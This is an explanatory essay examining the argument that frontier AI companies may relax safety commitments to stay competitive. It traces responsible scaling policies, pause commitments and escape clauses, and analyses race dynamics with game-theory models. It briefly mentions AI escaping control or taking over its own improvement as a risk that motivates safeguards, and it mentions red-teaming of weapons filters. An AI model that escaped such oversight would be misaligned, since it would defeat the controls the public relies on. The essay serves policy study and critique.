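# Does Staying at the AI Frontier Justify Relaxing Safety Commitments?

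## Frontier AI companies and their safety commitments

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several have published commitments to limit the dangers by testing each new model for hazardous abilities, guarding it against theft and, in some cases, stopping work if protections fall behind. Companies have revised these commitments repeatedly since 2023, and some of the revisions loosened them. Defenders of the looser commitments sometimes argue that a careful company that keeps a strict promise while its rivals press on will fall out of the leading group and then be unable to make AI safer.

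### The frontier in December 2026

The frontier is the small group of developers whose models are among the most capable at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers are behind by varying amounts, and a single release can change the order.

A place in this group depends on several resources that reinforce one another. A developer needs computing power ("compute") to train a model, which is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, which is why so many safety promises concern theft. A developer also needs researchers, though not always many. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) mentions companies that had reached the frontier of AI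 research with fewer than 30 employees, and for which a demanding security standard might mean taking the whole team off research. Customers bring in revenue for the next round of training. Officials want to hear from the companies whose models worry them, and Anthropic promised in 2024 to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than baseline protections.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a company with responsible practices can lead rivals to copy them. He says this influence is stronger when the company is ahead, but that it still has some when it is behind. He also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

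### What counts as a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to do or avoid something in order to limit risk. These commitments range from statements of principle to legal duties.

The most general safety commitments are in corporate charters. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its board consults an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on safety policy.

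Safety frameworks are far more detailed. A framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and the template was METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR wanted each developer to settle five matters in advance:

- which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe
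- which protections hold the risk down at present
- how the developer will test for early warning signs
- whether it will pause if protections cannot catch up
- how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

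Leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories mainly promised to write frameworks with concrete capability thresholds and matching safeguards.

Legislators have since turned parts of these commitments into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, though developers still choose those thresholds. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk. A company can keep its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, so it can change one without changing the other.

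### From threshold to pause: the case of biological weapons

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will put specified safeguards in place before continuing work or release. The usual example is help with biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build such a weapon already, and the fear is that a model might supply that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by guiding them through laboratory protocols.

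METR proposes protections against two ways people could misuse a model with dangerous capabilities. Users might get the model to help them through the ordinary product, so the developer needs monitoring, restrictions and reliable refusals. Thieves might steal the weights and remove the refusals, so the developer also needs strong information security. Under the proposal, a developer without adequate protection against misuse by users should not deploy the model, even internally. A developer without strong enough information security should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improves.

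Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure. The threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then deploy them. The policy gave an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background.

Anthropic would first check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested thoroughly. It counted a model as notably more capable after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines raw computation with improvements in method, or after six months of accumulated refinements. Anthropic would then test such a model comprehensively. If it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

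A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse once the model was deployed, and make its weights very hard for attackers other than states to steal. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would judge whether the safeguards met the standard. Before going ahead, they would share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust.

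If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fell short too, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was met. Training could resume before the deployment standard was met, so Anthropic could have kept building stronger models while still working on protections against misuse.

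Other companies set somewhat different thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" threshold, which means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, which covers helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

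The last element of these policies is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

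A developer can also pause without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment by then.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was that people who disagreed about AI could both accept them. Those who thought dangerous capabilities were far off would expect the policy to be a small burden because the thresholds would not be reached, while those who thought they were close would get a plan. The commitments were also meant to influence how companies behaved internally. Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the idea and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, lists as the first goal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* a "forcing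 function" that would make developers move urgently on safeguards. Painter, METR's policy director, makes the same point about company politics, saying that executives listen more to a security team once its unfinished work could delay the next model.

### The escape clause

METR saw from the start that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, and that this might even increase the risk. Its remedy was to let developers write some flexibility into their policies. One form of flexibility is an escape clause, which lets a developer loosen a commitment if rivals do not observe a similar one.

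The 2023 proposal would allow a developer to continue scaling in some scenarios, but only if it believed that other actors' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to continue rigorous testing and work with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included. METR also wanted the company to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". The company would have to describe the catastrophic risks as immediate, include its own systems among the sources, and accept accountability for the decision.

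Anthropic's first version set a narrower condition. The company could envisage loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary commercial rivalry did not qualify, and in a footnote the company ruled out relaxing the standard merely because other companies' language models were already dangerous.

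The 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These terms are close to METR's formula but weaker, because Anthropic did not have to exhaust other avenues first and had to acknowledge only a general level of risk, rather than tell the authorities that its own work had become unsafe.

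Speaking in early 2025, Painter raised practical questions that were still open: what would count as advocating for state intervention, how a company should keep the public informed, and whether a company that invoked the clause should face stricter transparency requirements. One possibility was for companies to demonstrate the dangerous capability directly to governments.

### Who can change a commitment

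Frontier AI developers can revise their own safety commitments. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had provisions for revision. In its original proposal, METR expected policies to evolve and asked only that developers not change them in a rushed or opaque way.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board does not need the consent of the Trust or of any government, customer or rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, requires the company to publish a new text no later than the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. The 2024 version also let the same two officers decide how to interpret unintended ambiguities until the next update.

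Outsiders can still discourage a company from changing its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, observe that the pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate protection, since doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Unlike a voluntary commitment, a statutory duty can be repealed only by lawmakers. But where the statute requires a company to follow its own framework, the company still writes many of the rules it must obey.

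### Four ways of relaxing a commitment

Relaxing a commitment means changing its terms so that it requires less. Anthropic provides an example of every kind of relaxation, partly because it keeps old versions of its commitments and a change log public.

- Removal: in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put the required safeguards in place.
- Narrowing: in May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.
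- Dependence on rivals: it now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety only while it believes it has a significant lead, and otherwise to match its competitors' protections if there is strong evidence that all of them have good ones.
- Conversion to a goal: security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, once a standard for future models, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

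A safety goal can still be specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, set in February, of finding ways around the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal had a target date of 1 January 2027 and was marked "moderate confidence". Anthropic completed it in October. If the company had missed the date, it would have had to say so publicly, but not to stop anything.

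Relaxing a commitment is also different from breaking one, though a single episode can involve both. Anthropic (2026) reports in its running list of policy versions that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline then in force, which was a small breach. The next version of the policy relaxed the commitment by extending the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had led to rushed testing.

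A developer may add a new safety measure while loosening an old one. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment, it kept its existing ASL-3 protections and began publishing Risk Reports, which describe the overall danger from its models and explain its reasons for proceeding. Such an addition may offset a relaxation, but it does not restore the earlier commitment.

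## The argument for relaxing commitments, premise by premise

According to the frontier argument, a safety-focused developer should relax a safety commitment when keeping it would make the developer lose its place at the frontier and, with it, the power to make AI safer. The argument's defenders have not set it out formally, but their statements contain five premises and a conclusion.

1. Others will build frontier AI whether or not this company does.
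2. The company can reduce risk more from the frontier than from behind it.
3. Keeping the commitment would cost the company its place at the frontier.
4. The company will use its influence for safety even when that is costly.
5. The safety gained by staying exceeds the safety lost by relaxing the commitment.

Therefore the company should relax the commitment.

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the pause commitment, comes closest to an official statement of the argument. Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which restraint works only if all developers show it. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would lose the ability to study safety or do much good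 for the public. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

### Earlier uses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The reasoning is older than any safety framework. OpenAI's 2018 charter stated that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, created a company that could pay investors a capped return, explaining that its mission would require billions of dollars for computing power and talent. OpenAI loosened a restraint on profit, not on dangerous models, but the justification was similar in that it could not stay at the cutting edge without the money. Futurism attributes a later exodus of staff to Microsoft's investment of billions and to OpenAI's decision to stop sharing its technology openly.

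Some of those who left founded Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the founders had formed two beliefs at OpenAI. One was the scaling hypothesis, that models keep improving as developers make them larger. The other was that a technology so important and so hard to predict and control needed careful builders.

In 2023 Anthropic published its reasons for building frontier models. It argued that much safety research needs large models, and acknowledged that such research might speed up dangerous technology. But too much caution, it said, would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Three years later Anthropic used the same reasoning to justify changing a promise about how it would develop frontier models.

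### Whether others will build it anyway

When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

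The argument assumes that if Anthropic stopped building frontier AI, it would make little difference to when others built it or how carefully. This is a stronger claim than that somebody would go on building it, which few people doubt. A pause might slow rivals who follow the leader's releases, or it might alarm governments into acting. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted action on the collective problem.

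Karnofsky, by contrast, predicts a long period in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high, so a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks pausing to warn others could still one day be Anthropic's best option, but he objects to promising it in advance. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong the evidence of danger must be for a pause to persuade anyone.

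The premise that others will carry on regardless may also hold for each company individually but not for all of them together. Anthropic can expect OpenAI and Google to continue if it stops, and they can expect the same of Anthropic. If all the leading companies stopped, the rest of the field might take much longer to reach the same level.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, a critic of the race to superintelligence, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one could build it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. On this view, a company that defends its work by arguing that the race is inevitable also has a duty to try to end the race.

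### Whether influence depends on the frontier

Amodei stated the second premise most clearly in October 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei wrote that being at the frontier makes the race to the top "hugely more effective". The race to the top is his name for the way a leading company's safety practices push rivals to match them.

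In his November essay, Amodei describes how this is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. Responsible practices also attract talented people, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

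Some of these channels depend more than others on a company being in the lead. Its recruits can embarrass a rival only if they could have joined either company, and strong researchers tend to want to work on strong models. A published technique is just as useful to a rival if it comes from the fifth-place company as from the leader.

A more sweeping version of the premise has become a slogan, "you can't do safety from second place". Its origin is unclear. Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints, describes it as a comment Anthropic made after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but does not name the speaker. By Amodei's account, that accord encouraged the industry to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and two other matters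 on Calvin's list better.

The slogan does not represent Amodei's view well, since he thinks a company that is behind still has some influence. It is also stronger than necessary for the frontier argument. A company in second place is still at the frontier, and if the slogan were literally true, only one developer could do anything for safety.

### Whether the promise would cost the company its place

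This premise is a prediction about a particular commitment, and in February 2026 Anthropic had no example of the predicted loss. Anthropic said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It was concerned about later levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

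Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy implied security against attacks by states. He saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, few companies could keep such a promise and remain at the frontier.

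The 2024 policy had an escape clause, so Anthropic could have kept the policy as written and still kept its place in the leading group by invoking the clause in the very situation it feared. Defenders of the change therefore need a reason to rewrite the policy rather than use the clause. Williams and Freund suggest that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the total risk even when it was adding a lot. Karnofsky predicts that nobody would have been alarmed, and that other developers would have learned that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. These may be good reasons for changing the policy openly and early, but they do not show that Anthropic would have fallen out of the leading group under the old text.

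Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, dropping the commitment gave up less than it seemed to. But the commitment also threatened Anthropic's position less, because a promise that a company will not keep cannot make it fall behind. The frontier argument is therefore strongest where the company would otherwise have kept its commitment.

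### Whether the company will use its influence at a cost

Staying at the frontier doesn't make anyone safer if a company uses its position only to stay there. Anthropic says it will "strive" to advance its recommendations for the industry by setting an example, solving technical problems and advocating policy. Amodei goes further, saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In his reply to Calvin, he listed sacrifices from the previous year but granted that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each.

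In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology business analyst Thompson argues that the same convictions have a different effect. Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety, he writes, gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. People who think their company's success is good for the world can pursue it with a clear conscience. They may be sincere, but an outsider can't infer from their sincerity how they will decide when safety and revenue conflict.

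The fourth premise is also in tension with the third. A company whose position is so fragile that keeping one promise would destroy it can hardly use its influence in ways that hurt its business. If it is strong enough to survive that harm, perhaps it could have survived keeping the promise too. The two premises are compatible only when keeping the promise would hurt the company much more than the other sacrifices would. This is true of a pause lasting years, which would do far more harm to the company than supporting an unwelcome bill or turning away some customers, but it is not true of a modest testing deadline.

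### Whether the gains exceed the losses

The last premise requires comparing a future in which the company keeps its commitment and falls behind the frontier with one in which it relaxes the commitment and stays there. Every difference between them counts, including the acceleration of the whole field that Amodei acknowledges. A company cannot count all the good it does at the frontier while counting only the loss of one safeguard as harm.

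The harms include the loss of the commitment's protection, the extra speed that the company's presence adds to the race, and damage to trust. Williams and Freund report that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic's other promises, and they worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own. Whether the gains outweigh these harms depends on how much safer the company makes the field and how much it speeds up the race.

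Proponents have not published an estimate of either side of the trade-off. Anthropic says only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". Amodei concedes many mistakes but believes that the company's six years of building frontier models validate its strategy as a whole. Even if he is right, a particular relaxation could still have been wrong if the company would have stayed at the frontier without it.

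### Research, example and policy

Staying at the frontier may offer a company three benefits: access to the strongest models for safety research, the chance to set an example that rivals follow, and a voice in policy. Defenders tend to mention these together, but the arguments based on them do not depend equally on all five premises. All three arguments require that the commitment really threatens the company's position and that the benefits of relaxing it outweigh the harms.

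| What staying promises | What it can largely do without | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Access for research | Costly use of influence over others | Research from behind the frontier being much less useful |
| An example to rivals | Deliberate lobbying or bargaining | Rivals copying costly practices as well as cheap ones |
| A voice in policy | The assumption that others will build AI whatever governments do | The company supporting rules that hurt its business |

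The research version of the argument depends least on what other people do. A company could ignore its rivals and its government and still make AI safer by studying strong models and publishing what it learned. But researchers can study a model that hasn't been released, so this version is a better defence of relaxing limits on training than of relaxing limits on release, although a company without revenue from new models would eventually struggle to train them. Researchers may also be able to study strong models without building their own. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who can examine its models. This is a partial substitute at most, because assessing a company's risks is a smaller job than running a large research programme, and the evaluators depend on somebody else having built the model.

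As evidence that it can influence competitors by example, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. OpenAI had the strongest model at the time, so if Anthropic did influence it, Anthropic did so without being in first place. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

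But relaxing a commitment sets an example too. If rivals copy what Anthropic does even when it is very burdensome, they might have copied a pause, and Anthropic would then have kept its place. If they copy only what is easy, the example will do little about the dangers that are difficult to prevent. A defender can answer that some safeguards, such as filters for questions about biological weapons, are burdensome enough that rivals would not have adopted them without an example to follow, but easy enough that they will follow one. That seems plausible. The argument from example then becomes a case for staying at the frontier to spread moderately burdensome safeguards, and Anthropic would have to show that these are worth more than the strict commitment it gave up.

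The policy version has the largest potential benefit, because a law can bind companies that would never follow an example. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. This version also demands the most from the company, which must use its access to ask for rules that restrict its own products. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation, and its efforts seemed to them to fall short of what its own reasoning requires. Anthropic has admitted that federal safety discussions had yet to make much progress and that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. If the company did win a law that held everyone to the same standard, its reason for relaxing the commitment would disappear, so the policy version can justify a temporary relaxation more easily than a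 permanent one.

CA23 attributes a more ambitious plan to Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to make later systems safe. The plan would require Anthropic to be first by a substantial margin, but CA23 expects the margin to be less than a month. Amodei rejects a similar description, writing that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

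### When the defence is bad design

A company can also defend a change by saying that the old commitment was a bad one. Karnofsky puts this reason first, ahead of competition, arguing that the old policy set unachievable targets and put pressure on the company's risk assessments. This defence does not need the first four premises of the frontier argument, because even a company with no competitors would have reason to replace a test that measured the wrong thing or a security rule that drew staff away from more useful work.

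The two defences lead to different remedies. If a commitment is badly designed, the company should replace it with one that aims at the same level of safety by better means. If a commitment is sound but too burdensome to keep alone, the company will want to aim lower until others make the same commitment. An outsider can therefore ask whether the new commitment would constrain the company about as much as the old one in the cases that matter.

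Anthropic used both defences for version 3.0, and they are hard to separate. Part of the pressure on risk assessment came from the prospect of a unilateral pause, which Karnofsky says could have been extremely damaging to the company. A pause is much more damaging when rivals do not pause, so competition partly caused this design flaw. The complaint that Anthropic may have protected its model weights at the expense of more ordinary security has nothing to do with rivals, so evidence for complaints like it should not count as evidence for the frontier argument.

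### Using the argument again

None of the five premises is about the content of the commitment, so a company that accepts them once can apply them to the next commitment that becomes burdensome. It may find them more persuasive each time, because stronger models need more demanding safeguards and a closer race makes delay a greater threat to the company's position.

Several relaxations can add up to a bad trade even if each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose a company's place at the frontier is worth 10 units of safety, and each of four relaxations gives up 3. Each time, the company compares 10 with 3 and relaxes, so it eventually gives up 12 units to keep something worth 10. A company that foresaw all four relaxations would have refused at the start, but each decision looks right to someone who treats the earlier losses as past.

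Karnofsky objects to treating every revision as suspect. He wants people to judge changes on their merits, and thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every policy change hard. That is a fair point about a single revision, but the company in the example ends up worse off by judging each revision separately. The frontier argument therefore also needs a condition, stated in advance, under which the company will accept falling behind.

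Anthropic has offered several possible limits. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a real limit, but it depends on people changing a belief they have strong reasons to keep, and he names no evidence that would change it. Anthropic also promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, whatever its rivals do. That sets a minimum, though Anthropic can revise it like the rest of the policy.

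Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a model when the company has a significant lead, or when all its competitors have strong protections that it does not yet match. These promises cover only "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the frontier argument is about.

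For that uncovered case, Anthropic has a procedure instead of a stopping point. If it thinks the danger from systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain why in its Risk Report. The report has to compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic has in effect set rules for a frontier argument it may need to make again. It must make that argument openly, and the two bodies can reject it, but the procedure does not specify a level of risk at which they should.

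Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it did so in November 2026, when it paused releases. Because this freedom does not oblige the company to pause, rivals, officials and employees cannot count on a pause, and the company can decide each time how to weigh its place at the frontier against the danger.

Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use this argument, and each time one relaxes its commitments, the others can cite that to justify relaxing theirs. One solution is a limit that binds all developers, because a company doesn't fall behind its competitors by obeying a rule that they must also obey. Amodei has proposed federal legislation of this kind, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he applies the same reasoning to countries when he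 raises concerns about authoritarian states, and a government could relax a national limit by arguing that a foreign rival had none. His plan therefore includes coordination with China on AI safety.

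## What theory says about races and self-binding promises

The frontier argument describes a race in which caution slows a company down. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have modelled such races, and economists have studied when a promise is worth keeping after it becomes painful. These models show what a company must believe before relaxing a promise makes sense, though nobody can use them to determine the risk of AI.

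### A race in which caution costs speed

An early model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
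4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, which is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

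The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

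A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
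|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A leader that sees a close rival knows it must cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to take risks. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

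The model explains why teams cut their precautions, but it does little to justify a careful team doing so. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each has the same 1/n chance of winning whether all of them are fully safe or all are reckless, so cutting precautions together adds danger without improving anyone's chances. Teams in the model also cut precautions only if they feel some enmity towards their rivals. A company that only wants AI to turn out safely, whoever builds it, has no enmity (e = 0) and would take every precaution.

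Armstrong and colleagues also left out most of what the frontier argument is about. In their model, each team chooses once and one team wins everything. No team can persuade a rival to be more careful, publish a safety technique or lobby for a law, so being near the front matters only as a chance to win.

### A team that believes it is safer

A small change to the model gives a careful team a reason to reduce its precautions. Suppose the team has no enmity but believes its rival will keep to a fixed, lower level of safety. Winning would then prevent a more dangerous AI from arriving first. If the team's safety level is 0.9, the rival's is 0.5 and each has an even chance of winning, giving up one percentage point of safety makes disaster less likely only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than 1.25 points. The required increase grows as the team's safety level falls towards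 the rival's, because winning then reduces the risk by less. The team may therefore have reason to reduce its precautions somewhat, but never to the rival's level.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes the same motive in a model of when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Tan first assumes that both developers are equally safe. A catastrophe would then hurt the leader and the follower alike, so the harm is in both payoffs and cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. Fear of even the most severe catastrophe therefore doesn't delay either developer.

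If a developer thinks it is safer than its rival, it has more reason to race the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. Tan calls this added reason the saviour premium, and it equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of getting AI right. With a difference of ten percentage points, a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm adds 100 to the case for going first, and one that does 10,000 adds 1,000.

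Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. This is a serious problem for the frontier argument because every company that uses it relies on its own judgment of how careful it is. Tan's conclusions also depend on the bleak assumption that the follower gets almost nothing and cannot make the outcome safer by waiting. If one side's restraint gives both sides more time for safety research, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out.

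### Three games with different advice

Whether restraint by one company leads to restraint by others depends on what the others want. Three small games show the possibilities. In each cell, the first number is the careful company's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers show only how each company ranks the outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

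| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. In a race with this structure, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so enforcement matters less than assurance that the other will pause.

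| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the last game, the careful company has the same preferences as in the stag hunt, but its rival is an opportunist that prefers racing to pausing whatever the company does. The rival even prefers a joint race to a joint pause. If the company pauses, the rival gains.

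| Opportunist's race | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the type of game depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses anything. If somebody builds, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the AI escapes control, in which case everyone loses D. When one side has paused, the other does better to pause too if the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more.

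In a related model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a side that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If catastrophe had zero value for both sides, two evenly matched sides would both do better by pausing together, even if racing guaranteed victory over a rival that paused, as long as the difference in value between winning and losing safely was less than 30 percent of the value of winning.

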